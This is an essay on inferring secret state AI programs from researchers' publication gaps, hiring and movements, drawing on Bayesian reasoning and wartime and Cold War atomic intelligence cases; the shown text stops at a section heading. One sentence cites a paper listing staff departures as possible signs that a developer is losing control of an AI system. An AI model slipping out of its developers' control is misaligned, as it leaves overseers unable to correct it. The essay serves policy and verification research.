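# Personnel, hiring and publication patterns as evidence of secret or military AI programs

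## Why a secret AI program would leave traces in people and papers

Personnel and publication evidence is what outsiders can learn about a country's secret research from its scientists' public behavior, including what they publish, when they stop publishing, where they travel, who hires them and where they move. Intelligence services have used it to look for weapons programs since the Second World War, when a Soviet physicist took the absence of fission papers from American journals as a sign of a bomb project. Most of it is open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as journals, job advertisements and conference lists. Many of the methods come from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, authors and citations.

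Several writers on AI policy now propose looking for secret AI work in the same way. A national AI program is AI development that a state directs or controls, whether open or secret, civilian or military. It is covert if the state hides the program's existence or true purpose.

One reason to watch researchers, who have names, employers and publication lists, is that the machines they use can be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centers only if they draw about 10 megawatts or more. That is enough power for some 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of AI computing capacity. A site too small to train a leading model is often large enough for developing new methods. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic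 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher concludes that AI research looks harder to detect than past weapons programs, since chips and data centers are its only inputs with much of a physical footprint.

### From a decision to a gap in the record

A covert AI program would start as a public one does, with a state's decision to build, but the state would not announce it. In the United States, the case for such a decision has been public for some time. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" at the head of its recommendations. The program's goal would be artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work).

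A state running a secret AI program needs people who can do the work, and there are not many. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) refers to hundreds to thousands of experts with the skills to contribute to frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), chip design or chip fabrication. Many of them publish papers, speak at conferences and have colleagues who notice when they leave. Recruiting them leaves an early trace, because outsiders can see the vacancies. If the state has to advertise, the job advertisements are also a trace.

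The program also needs somewhere for these people to work. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the sealed buildings where American defense organizations handle highly classified material, with armed guards, no phones, computers cut off from outside networks, and staff who mostly see only their own compartment. An AI project on the Manhattan model would probably need even tighter security, including its own isolated servers. Staff would have to work on site, and move if the site is far away. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, gives an extreme example of such a move. By the late 1940s, the Soviet Union had pressed hundreds of German scientists into nuclear work at Institut A, a secret facility near Sukhumi in Soviet Georgia. Outsiders can sometimes spot a relocation like this because specialists gather in a place with no ordinary reason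 to attract them.

Once researchers know secrets, the state has reason to control what they write and where they go, and it may already have the legal means. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, collect the American precedents. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information on the manufacture of atomic weapons secret by default, from the moment anyone produced it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, agencies can forbid inventors to publish or use their inventions, and over the decades they have issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography patents. Travel is also a risk, because a foreign intelligence service can approach a scientist more easily abroad than at home. When the state restricts publication and travel, researchers' papers stop appearing and familiar names disappear from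 conference programs.

Someone has to look for these traces. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that intelligence agencies might surveil a rival's AI researchers for changes in behavior that point to a secret project. An observer with only public sources can do a weaker version of this by following a cohort, a fixed list of researchers, from year to year. Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent, since Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency systematically collects and analyzes scientific literature as part of that work.

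*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses whistleblowers, interviews and espionage, all of which rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret within a large group. Unlike a leak, a gap in a publication record can appear even if every member of the program is loyal, but it comes without a source who can explain it.

Any of these traces can be missing. A state might hire graduates who don't appear on any list, or set up its program inside an existing company so that nobody changes employers. It might also let recruits keep publishing harmless work. Small programs are especially hard to detect because, as *How to Catch a GPU* points out, smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces of every kind.

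### Existence, purpose, size and progress

An observer may want to know whether a secret program exists, whether it is military, how large it is and how advanced it is. A trace that helps answer one of these questions may not help answer the others.

If twelve specialists in training large models leave three universities within a year and none of them publishes again, that is some evidence that a program exists, because a state may have hired them for work they cannot discuss. It is almost no evidence of the program's purpose, since an army, a civilian ministry and a company protecting trade secrets could all produce the same silence. To judge purpose, an observer needs other details, such as a new employer that depends on defense contracts or a job posting that requires a security clearance. A state can also hide a military aim inside a civilian program it has announced, in which case the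 program is publicly known and there may be no gap in the record.

If a program did hire the twelve researchers, twelve is only a minimum for its size. It may also have hired people who never published, such as engineers who keep a data center running. Headcount is also a poor guide to computing power, which matters at least as much.

A program's progress is the hardest thing to judge. Researchers stop publishing when they join, which helps to date the program's start but reveals little about whether the team is close to success or stuck. An observer can't predict progress from the number of researchers either. Scher cites industry reports that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail at larger scale, so results depend on experiments the observer cannot see. Even when outsiders know who the developer is and it eventually announces its results, they learn of them late. The AI Futures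 Project, a forecasting group, guessed in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that three to nine months typically pass between a company gaining a new frontier capability and the public hearing of it.

### How many experts there are to watch

This reasoning depends on the recruits coming from a group small enough to track. Scher and colleagues' estimates of the group's size range from a few hundred people to tens of millions, depending on who counts as an expert.

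| Pool | Estimated size | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | A common belief in the field, and one laboratory head's figure of under 150 |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 contributors credited on six models, rounded up |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Headcounts of ten companies, which add up to 896,000 |
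| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | 8 million users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face; 4.8 million students of one online course |

The figure of 5,000 matters most for tracking, but it is rough. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named for OpenAI's GPT-5 (470), Google's Gemini 1.5 (1,135), Meta's Llama 3 (559) and three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 (199), Qwen3 (177) and Kimi K2 (168). They then nearly doubled the total to allow for companies that publish no usable list, including Anthropic and xAI. The lists date from 2024 and 2025, and companies differ in whom they credit. Someone who changed employers between two models could be counted twice. The missing lists are a bigger problem than these errors, because an observer who relies on credit lists cannot notice when someone disappears from a company that never published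 one.

The smallest figure has even less evidence behind it. In a 2025 interview, David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with very expensive computing power to build a frontier model. That is one executive's opinion about whom to put in charge. A program would need many people besides its leaders, and it might manage with leaders Luan would not have picked.

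Whether tracking can work depends on which pool of people the observer watches, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 5 percent of researchers drop out of public view every year for ordinary reasons, and a covert program hires 200 people. If all of them come from the 5,000 staff of the top companies, the observer sees about 450 disappearances instead of the usual 250, and the excess is hard to miss. Among 70,000 conference attendees, the usual number is 3,500, and 200 more could pass for a slightly unusual year. Among ten million people with basic knowledge, the usual number is 500,000, and 200 more would be undetectable.

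A short list of researchers gives a clear signal, but only about the people on it, and a state can get around it by recruiting people just outside it. A longer list covers more of the possible recruits but makes the signal harder to pick out. Scher and colleagues think there are few enough top researchers that states could feasibly track a significant fraction of them. Scher's later paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable overall estimate of the researchers who matter, and its argument that the pool is limited assumes that humans, not AI systems, still do most of the research.

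An observer interested only in China would narrow the pool further by starting with the three Chinese models, whose lists have 544 names between them. A few analysts with access to publication databases could track a group of that size, though it leaves out everyone at Chinese universities, military institutes and other companies.

### How much a trace should change an observer's mind

An indicator is an observable fact that a covert program would make more likely or less likely. To recognize one, an observer needs a baseline, which is the level of publishing, travel or hiring to expect if nothing unusual is happening. The 5 percent in the example above was a baseline. A confounder is another cause, such as commercial secrecy, that produces the same trace as a covert program. A false positive is an alarm raised when there is no such program.

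Two numbers then determine what the observer should believe. The base rate is how probable a covert program is before the new evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if a covert program exists, divided by how probable it is if none exists. Bayes' rule joins them, with the probabilities written as odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Take an observer who puts the chance of a covert program at 10 percent, which is odds of 1 to 9. A group of leading researchers goes quiet. The observer thinks this would happen with a probability of 60 percent if there were a program and 20 percent if there were not, so the likelihood ratio is 3:

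1/9 × 0.6/0.2 = 1/3, or a probability of 25 percent.

The suspicion is now more than twice as likely to be right, but it is still probably wrong. If the researchers had kept publishing, the ratio would have been 0.4/0.8, and the observer's estimate would have fallen to about 5 percent. Continued publication is therefore evidence against a program, if the observer is right about how often a program would silence its people.

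The starting figure of 10 percent was arbitrary, and there is no agreed value to replace it. Scher and colleagues judged in late 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but warned that this could change as governments recognized the stakes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists the size of the risk from secret AI projects among its open questions. The AI Futures Project has tried to model covert projects in some detail, but it reports in *Additional research for Plan A* that its team members had different intuitions and that substantial uncertainty remains. The choice of starting figure matters because the same likelihood ratio of 3 takes an observer who starts at 1 percent to about 3 percent, and one who starts at 30 percent to 56 percent.

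The main difficulty, however, is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, because an indicator is informative only if it is rare when no covert program exists. If groups of leading researchers go quiet 60 percent of the time when there is a program, as before, but 50 percent of the time when there isn't, the ratio is 1.2. An observer who initially put the probability of a program at 10 percent would then raise it only to 12 percent. If they went quiet only 2 percent of the time without a program, the ratio would be 30 and the observer would end at 77 percent. Several weak indicators can together be stronger evidence, as long as they don't all result from the same confounder.

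Intelligence analysts call this property of evidence diagnosticity. Heuer (1999) set out a procedure for judging it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles written for the CIA. The analyst makes a table with the competing hypotheses across the top and the items of evidence down the side, then judges how well each item separates one hypothesis from another. In the chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer warns that people are rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities. When an AI researcher stops publishing, the hypotheses have to include a start-up that has not launched, a move into management and an employer that no longer publishes, as well as a covert program, or the analyst will overrate the evidence for the program.

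Some of these traces can have other causes. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to confine knowledge of their newest systems to a few teams plus leadership and security staff, and a researcher on one of those teams would look from outside much like a recruit to a state program. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) lists unexplained shifts in a laboratory's hiring or research, along with departures of researchers, as possible signs that a developer is losing control of an AI system. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), which looked for AI-written text in official documents, cautions that differences in publication norms and document types can distort comparisons between countries. It is safer to compare a Chinese laboratory's output with its own earlier record, or with that of similar Chinese laboratories, than with an American one.

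## What silence and normality revealed about wartime atomic research

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, inferred a bomb project from the absence of fission papers and wrote to Stalin about it in 1942. In the same period, British analysts saw that German physicists were still lecturing and publishing, and concluded that Germany had no large bomb project. Both conclusions were correct, and they are the best-known successes of this kind of reasoning, but in both cases publication patterns were an imperfect guide. American physicists stopped publishing on fission before the United States had much of a program, and Germany had a small secret uranium project throughout the war.

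At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, when a neutron strikes it. Within weeks, nuclear physicists in several countries were studying it. If each split releases two or more neutrons, these can split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might run slowly in a power reactor or almost instantly in a bomb.

### How American papers on fission disappeared

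The idea that American physicists should stop publishing on fission came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, and no government ordered them to do it. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, traces the idea to 1935, when Szilard, then in England, proposed that nuclear physicists show their most dangerous results only to colleagues in a few friendly countries. British physicists found the secrecy alien and the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right that the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind would not work.

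In New York in early 1939, Szilard tried again to persuade physicists to withhold their results. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem, that physicists might have to stop publishing and that he would cable if they did. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed he had dropped the idea. In March they announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing and had already sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, an American journal. German troops had just marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the journal to delay publication.

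At the end of March, Szilard's circle cabled a detailed plan to Joliot's team in Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share manuscripts privately. The editor of the *Physical Review* joined, as did a rival group in Washington, and two prominent British physicists promised their support. Joliot refused because he disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees. His team also needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power, and an American press report had led the French to think that the main result was already public.

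Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official 1945 account, attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart is more reliable here because he quotes the cables, and the French cable cites the press report.

On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed a French note estimating that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. *Laboratory Life Instead of Nuclear Weapons* (Forstner, 2022) reports that the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German army on 24 April about the possibility of a new explosive. According to Weart, the French note prompted that letter and a similar warning in Britain.

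When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Americans carried on for most of another year, with a few exceptions. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. That spring he tried to persuade Fermi to suppress a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good moderator (the material that slows neutrons in a reactor). Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the result secret after the senior physicist at Columbia asked him to. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner delayed publication at Szilard's urging.

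Then, on 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reporting that they had seen uranium turn into neptunium. This was the first step on the route Turner had described, but McMillan and Abelson saw no connection to bombs. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already proposing a review plan to journal editors, and the protest helped him get it accepted. Under the plan, which was voluntary, editors sent papers that might be sensitive to Breit, who circulated them by mail to a small subcommittee and then told the editors whether to print them. The subcommittee passed papers it considered harmless and held back the others, which Breit expected to publish later with their original dates.

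After McMillan and Abelson's letter on neptunium, the obvious next question was what the element decays into. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues reported the answer, plutonium, in two letters they sent to the *Physical Review* in January and March 1941. According to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), the journal printed them in April 1946, from its editor's list of 18 withheld papers and letters. If that list is nearly complete, only a few papers a year were missing. A gap that small would hardly have shown in a count of physics articles, though a reader waiting for a follow-up to the neptunium letter might have noticed it.

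The censorship kept the content of the research secret, although the silence showed attentive readers that there was something to hide. Later in 1940 German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water that they never had enough of. Fermi's figure would have corrected their mistake.

Eventually, noticing the silence did not even require close attention. TIME reported during the war that American scientific publications had adopted voluntary censorship, that atom-smashing research at the University of California was now secret, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

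Yet in June 1940, when Breit's system was taking shape, there was almost no program for it to protect. According to Smyth's figures, the army and navy had provided $6,000 for materials, and the first proper contract, for $40,000, came in November 1940. A year later the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million. The silence of 1940 was a sign that some physicists thought a bomb possible and feared that Germany would build one first, not a sign of a large state project.

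Smyth also mentions that Breit soon received almost no papers, because most American physicists had gone into war work. Many of them were working on radar. By 1942, then, censorship and a shortage of people doing ordinary physics both contributed to the gap in publications.

### Flerov's letter to Stalin

In 1940 Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without a neutron striking it, and the *Physical Review* printed their short note. The discovery should have drawn replies from better-equipped laboratories. In early 1942, when his unit was near Voronezh, Flerov looked for replies in the university library's foreign journals and found none. The leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission.

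That spring Flyorov wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet work on uranium, which had largely stopped after the German invasion. In the popular version of what followed, given in Scientific Russia's short profile *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the intelligence services confirmed Flyorov's suspicion, and in 1943 the authorities recalled him from the front to work on the bomb.

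The missing replies alone would have been weak evidence, since scientists often ignore short notes. That habit is a much poorer explanation for why a whole subject disappeared, along with its best-known authors, a year and a half after it was the most exciting topic in physics. Radar work could explain why some of them were busy, but less easily why nobody was left to write about fission.

Flerov was lucky with his timing, however. A year earlier, he would have found much the same gap in the journals, with only a handful of small university contracts behind it. By the spring of 1942, the American project was about to become an industrial one. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, dates Roosevelt's approval for the move from experiments to production to 17 June 1942, about two months after Flerov's letter. The journals showed no sign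 of that change because the papers had stopped long before.

Moscow also had better information than the journals. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* cites a Soviet file according to which Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British project, first handed over material in September 1941. Soviet agents in London reported that same autumn on the British government's own study of a uranium bomb. On the American side, Merkulov (1944), in *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, wrote as head of Soviet state security that agents had supplied important data on the start of the work in 1942 and 1943. (He also named Robert Oppenheimer, later the scientific head of the American project, as an informant. Historians dispute that, and it is a reason to treat the letter as an agency's account of its own successes.)

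The order of events in the popular version is therefore doubtful. The first espionage reports reached Moscow at least half a year before Flerov wrote, so the Soviet Union did not find out about the American bomb from a gap in a journal, though his letter could have confirmed the reports. Historians of the Soviet project, including David Holloway in *Stalin and the Bomb*, generally give the espionage more weight and treat the letter as one prompt among several. In September 1942 the government ordered uranium research to resume, and the letter may have helped. Flerov had seen none of the secret reports and could judge as a physicist whether a bomb made sense, so his independent view was of some use to intelligence officers worried about planted documents.

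### How the Allies followed German physicists

The British began watching German scientists in 1940. According to Houghton, the MAUD Committee, a group of physicists advising the government on uranium, listed the Germans whom a bomb project would need, starting with Werner Heisenberg. Analysts obtained German journals through neutral countries and searched university course lists for the names. They reasoned in the opposite direction from Flerov. Germany had few nuclear physicists, so a crash program would have to take most of them from their universities and put them to work together. A professor still listed as giving his usual lectures had probably not been moved to a secret laboratory.

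Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Birmingham, did some of this reading with his assistant Fuchs, who was passing British secrets to Moscow at the time. Peierls recalled in his memoirs that most of the German physicists appeared to be in their normal places and teaching their normal subjects, which he took as evidence against a large project. He was a good judge of what a bomb would take, since he and Otto Frisch had calculated in 1940 that a few pounds of pure uranium-235, the rare form that undergoes fission most readily, would be enough.

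Peierls also knew from experience that an open paper can coexist with secret work. In *Sir Rudolf Peierls's Interview* (Sherwin, 1979), he said he had hesitated to publish a formula for the critical size of a chain reaction because the topic was dangerous. Frisch then persuaded him that a fast chain reaction in ordinary uranium was impractical, so he saw no reason to withhold the formula. When the two men applied it to pure uranium-235 and got an alarming answer, they wrote up the result in a secret document. A German reader of the published paper would have seen a British physicist working openly on fission and could not have known about the secret document.

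Course lists can also miss secret work, because a scientist can give two lectures a week and spend the other days on a reactor. Some members of the German project did roughly this.

In mid-1942 Reginald Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence, noticed that German journals reaching London suddenly contained papers on fission, according to Watson's popular account *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018). The papers' dates showed that the scientists had done the research in 1940 or 1941 but had submitted it only between February and April 1942. Jones inferred that the German authorities had kept the work secret while they thought a bomb possible, had then decided that it was impractical, and were now letting the scientists claim their discoveries.

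The delay was better evidence than normal publishing would have been, because it showed that a ban had existed and had ended. It also fits what is known of German decisions. The army was losing interest in uranium by early 1942. An exchange in The New York Review of Books records that on 4 June that year Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that Germany could not then afford to build a bomb.

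Jones had other sources that supported the same conclusion. Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian scientist in Berlin who spied for Britain, reported in June that Germany would not go ahead with a bomb. Three German physicists visiting the heavy-water plant at Vemork in Norway told the resistance much the same. A Norwegian at the plant added that its shipments went to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, which suggested experiments rather than production.

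Watson's further claim that the British "knew" from then on that there would be no German bomb is too strong. According to Houghton, British intelligence spent the rest of the war looking for a link between the German scientists, their uranium and heavy water, and the large industrial effort that a bomb would need, which it would not have done if it had been certain. The evidence of 1942 made a German bomb unlikely, and two and a half years of finding nothing made it less likely still.

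### Why the Americans read the same evidence differently

American scientists saw some of the same German papers and came to the opposite conclusion. Houghton reports that they found prominent Germans writing openly on atomic physics and isotope separation, topics that American censorship covered, and decided the Nazi government had allowed this to fool the Allies.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on that suspicion. An analyst might think a large German bomb program is as likely as not. If papers like these would appear only 5 percent of the time with such a program and 50 percent of the time without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 and the analyst's estimate drops from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If the analyst thinks that Germans with a program would print decoys half the time, the ratio is 1, the estimate stays at 50 percent, and nothing else they publish could lower it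 either.

The two allies also disagreed about why so little information was coming out of Germany. Decoded German messages in 1943 contained a great deal about rockets, submarines and new aircraft, but nothing about atomic weapons. Watson presents this as a strong sign that there was no bomb project. American officials thought it meant that Germany was keeping its uranium work more secret than its rockets. The British had the better argument, because a project on the scale of the American one would have needed factories, power and thousands of workers, and the German state was failing to hide much smaller things.

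The Americans also based their estimates of German progress on their own timetable and their respect for German physics. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who then led the scientific work on the American bomb, warned that if the Germans knew what his team knew, they should be dropping fission bombs in 1943. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought it unsafe to assume that the Germans had been any less efficient. That December Vannevar Bush, the president's science adviser, admitted in a report that there was "almost no real information" on German progress, but still thought it entirely possible that Germany was six months to a year ahead.

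Bush had meanwhile tried to find the plants themselves by looking for places in Germany that used unusual amounts of electricity. He gave up by September 1942, because the power stations had been growing for ordinary reasons and a secret plant could have drawn on the existing grid.

In September 1943 General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, took charge of foreign atomic intelligence and focused it largely on named people. Oppenheimer gave Groves's intelligence officer, Robert Furman, a list of leading German physicists and chemists, and advised him to find out where the specialists were and what they were doing, since a program would be hard to run without them. Other physicists suggested looking for new connections between scientists, engineers and industrial firms, as a sign that the Germans were turning theory into a weapon.

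Horace Calvert, an oil-industry lawyer turned intelligence officer, opened a London office for the work in January 1944. His team interviewed refugees, read physics journals and searched German newspapers for mentions of the people on the list. They knew that many leading scientists were at Peenemünde, the secret rocket center, but believed that none of the nuclear physicists were. They still did not know where Heisenberg, Otto Hahn and most of the other prominent scientists were. Calvert assumed they were working together and that finding a few would lead him to the rest. Eventually the team had recent addresses for more than half of the scientists and dossiers on the most important ones.

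This part of the work succeeded, but it did not settle whether Germany was building a bomb, because physicists' addresses showed where they lived and not what they were working on. Niels Bohr, who reached the United States in December 1943, had talked to Heisenberg in Copenhagen in 1941 and came away thinking that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. Heisenberg later gave a very different account of the conversation. Houghton thinks it safe to assume that Furman heard Bohr's version. If so, Furman heard an account from a first-rate witness that was more alarming and less accurate than the evidence from the lecture lists.

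### What the Alsos mission found

Groves's field team, the Alsos mission, settled the question by following the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany, using Calvert's addresses as its list of targets. Its scientific chief was Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist who knew many of the Germans personally. In November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg and went through the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues. The papers showed that the Germans were still trying to get a small reactor to work and were nowhere near a bomb. In the spring of 1945 Alsos found the last experimental reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch in southwestern Germany.

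Historians still argue about why German physicists did not build a bomb. Goudsmit maintained after the war that Heisenberg had failed and then invented moral scruples to cover it up. Perutz, reviewing later evidence in *War on Heisenberg*, concludes that the German physicists wanted a reactor, not a bomb, and mentions that Goudsmit eventually apologized to Heisenberg. The reason made no difference to an outside observer in 1943, because the scientists would have kept giving lectures whether they were unable or unwilling to build a bomb.

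Forstner's study of the German project, known as the Uranium Club, explains why it was so hard to see in personnel records. The army took over its organization in October 1939 but gave the work to existing groups at universities such as Leipzig, Hamburg, Munich and Vienna, rather than gathering the scientists at one site. The physicists therefore stayed at their usual posts. The Vienna group measured how neutrons scatter, which was close to its members' prewar work, and put the results into secret reports.

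Normality was therefore good evidence that any secret program was small, but poor evidence that there was none. Peierls correctly concluded that Germany had no crash program, though he would have been wrong to conclude that it had no secret uranium work.

### One kind of silence, four kinds of program

The American and Soviet stories make silence look like a more reliable sign of a bomb project than it was, partly because they leave out the other countries that went silent. Weart's account covers four countries that did, and their programs differed greatly.

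| Country | When fission papers stopped | Program at the time | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | September 1939 | Joliot's team in Paris, interested mainly in nuclear power | Germany occupied France in 1940; some of the team continued in England |
| Britain | September 1939 | Small university groups, with a government committee from April 1940 | Many of its scientists joined the American project |
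| Germany | September 1939, with some papers released from early 1942 | Scattered research groups under the army | Reactor experiments until 1945 |
| United States | Mid-1940 | A few university groups and $6,000 of federal money | An atomic bomb in 1945 |

All four programs involved some secret or restricted work on uranium, so silence was a sign of real work each time. But only one of them built a bomb during the war, and it was probably no bigger than the others when its scientists fell silent.

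Weart's statement that German scientists withheld work on fission also holds only for the first two and a half years of the war. The papers that Jones read were on fission, and the articles that worried the Americans were on closely related subjects, so from 1942 the German silence had at least partly lifted. The secret project continued after that. An observer who expected silence for as long as a program existed would have ruled out a German program three years too early, although the mistake would not have mattered to anyone worried only about a bomb.

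### When the inference worked

The field was small enough for Flerov and Jones to know in full. In early 1939 only two groups in the world, Joliot's and the one at Columbia, were doing the experiment that detected neutrons from fission. A single editor's office handled nearly every important American physics paper. A physicist who had published on uranium knew who the others were, what they had last reported and what they would naturally try next. Flerov didn't need a statistical test to notice a drop in papers, and a test might not have helped him with so few to count.

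Secrecy about fission was also easier to interpret because fission had so few uses. When physicists hide work on a subject with many commercial applications, the most likely reason is money. In 1940 fission had two possible applications, a reactor and a bomb, and no company was selling either. Even so, American scientists assumed that German secrecy from 1939 to 1942 concealed work on a bomb, when the work was mostly on a reactor.

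American papers on fission stopped abruptly while the country was still at peace. Breit's committee began its work a year and a half before the attack on Pearl Harbor, when American scientists had no other pressing reason to drop the subject. In Europe the papers stopped in the month that war broke out, when scientists were withholding anything remotely military, so the silence there had less to do with fission in particular. Jones also got his evidence from a sudden change, the return of the papers.

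The last condition is a reader who knows what should have been published and is ready to believe what its absence implies. German physicists had that knowledge. They followed the *Physical Review* closely, and Forstner notes that results it printed in March and April 1940 confirmed a key assumption of Heisenberg's about uranium-235. They were as well placed as Flerov to see that the subject then disappeared. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project*, a 2013 essay, found almost nothing in print on the question and cautions that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that the Germans were unaware of the project, since someone may have known and not been believed.

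The German physicists did not expect an American bomb. Ten of them were in British custody at Farm Hall, a country house with hidden microphones, when they heard about Hiroshima in August 1945. According to *Bomb Apologetics*, they were astounded because they had believed they were far ahead of the Allies. Peierls told Sherwin that they at first thought the news was a bluff. They had judged the industrial effort too great for Germany in wartime and had assumed that the Americans would not attempt it either, so a gap in the American journals would have meant little to them.

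## Cold War and later cases, correct and mistaken

In the summer of 1945, while the British held ten leading German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, others were on their way to the Soviet Union. British intelligence reported in June that Nikolaus Riehl, an expert on making uranium metal, had gone there with six colleagues. Four days after Hiroshima, word came that Gustav Hertz had flown to Moscow. Hertz, a Nobel laureate, had discovered gaseous diffusion, a way of separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. American and British analysts spent the next ten years tracking these people to learn how the Soviet bomb project worked. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* (Lowenhaupt, 1967), written for the CIA's then-secret in-house journal, describes the effort.

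### Finding the scientists through their letters

The Soviet Union was recruiting many hundreds of German and Austrian specialists for various programs, and the analysts did not identify those bound for atomic work until the end of 1945. This group included well over a hundred technicians, organized under a few good scientists. Most of the leaders were well known, so their specialties gave some idea of their assignments. Riehl would probably make uranium metal again. Manfred von Ardenne, Germany's leading builder of cyclotrons (a type of particle accelerator), would probably work with those. But the analysts could not confirm this and did not know where most of the groups were.

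Letters home were the best source. In October 1946 Riehl wrote from Elektrostal, a small town about 60 kilometers east of Moscow. Early the next year, four scientists who had been to the Soviet Union for job interviews defected to the West. One of them, Adolf Krebs, reported that Hertz's group was working on isotope separation near Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, and that Riehl's was producing uranium metal in quantity. He also said that the chemist Max Volmer was working on heavy water. This last report surprised the analysts, who already knew of a separate German group doing the same work in Moscow.

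After these defections the Soviet authorities censored the letters strictly and gave all the scientists the same return address, a post office box in Moscow, but the scientists could still write about the weather. In 1951 British analysts used their remarks about it to find a group of radiation biologists under Hans Born. They compared the weather in the letters with Soviet weather charts for the same days, marked the matching regions on maps, and laid about a dozen of the maps over one another. Only one stretch of the Urals was marked on all of them.

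A man who traveled from Sukhumi to join Born's group also described his trip. He spent a day in a city with an underground railway, which could only be Moscow, stopped overnight in another large town, and then went on for five hours by train and two by bus. Based on railway timetables, the only likely destination was 20 to 30 miles from Kyshtym. The reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb was in the same area.

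The analysts used a telephone directory to find an even more important site. A newspaper clipping from 1944 gave a west Moscow address for "Laboratory No. 2 of the Academy of Sciences." The Biographic Register, an office that kept files on individuals, rearranged the 1951 Moscow directory by street address and by number. Several hundred people were listed under the three telephone numbers at the laboratory's address. They included Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and Georgy Flerov, who had written to Stalin about the missing American papers. The directory also showed that a defector had been wrong to place Isaak Kikoin, the head of Soviet work on gaseous diffusion, at Laboratory No. 3.

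Analysts made other mistakes about where people were. Krebs had heard that a group of reactor specialists under Heinz Pose was going somewhere east of the Urals. Analysts later used remarks in the group's letters about train times, swimming and the nearest hospital to place it at Obninsk, southwest of Moscow. In August 1953 a Western attaché took photographs there from the railway that showed a stack almost 210 feet high, of the kind a reactor usually needs. A year later the Soviet Union announced that the world's first atomic power station was running at Obninsk.

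### Why the first Soviet bomb came as a surprise

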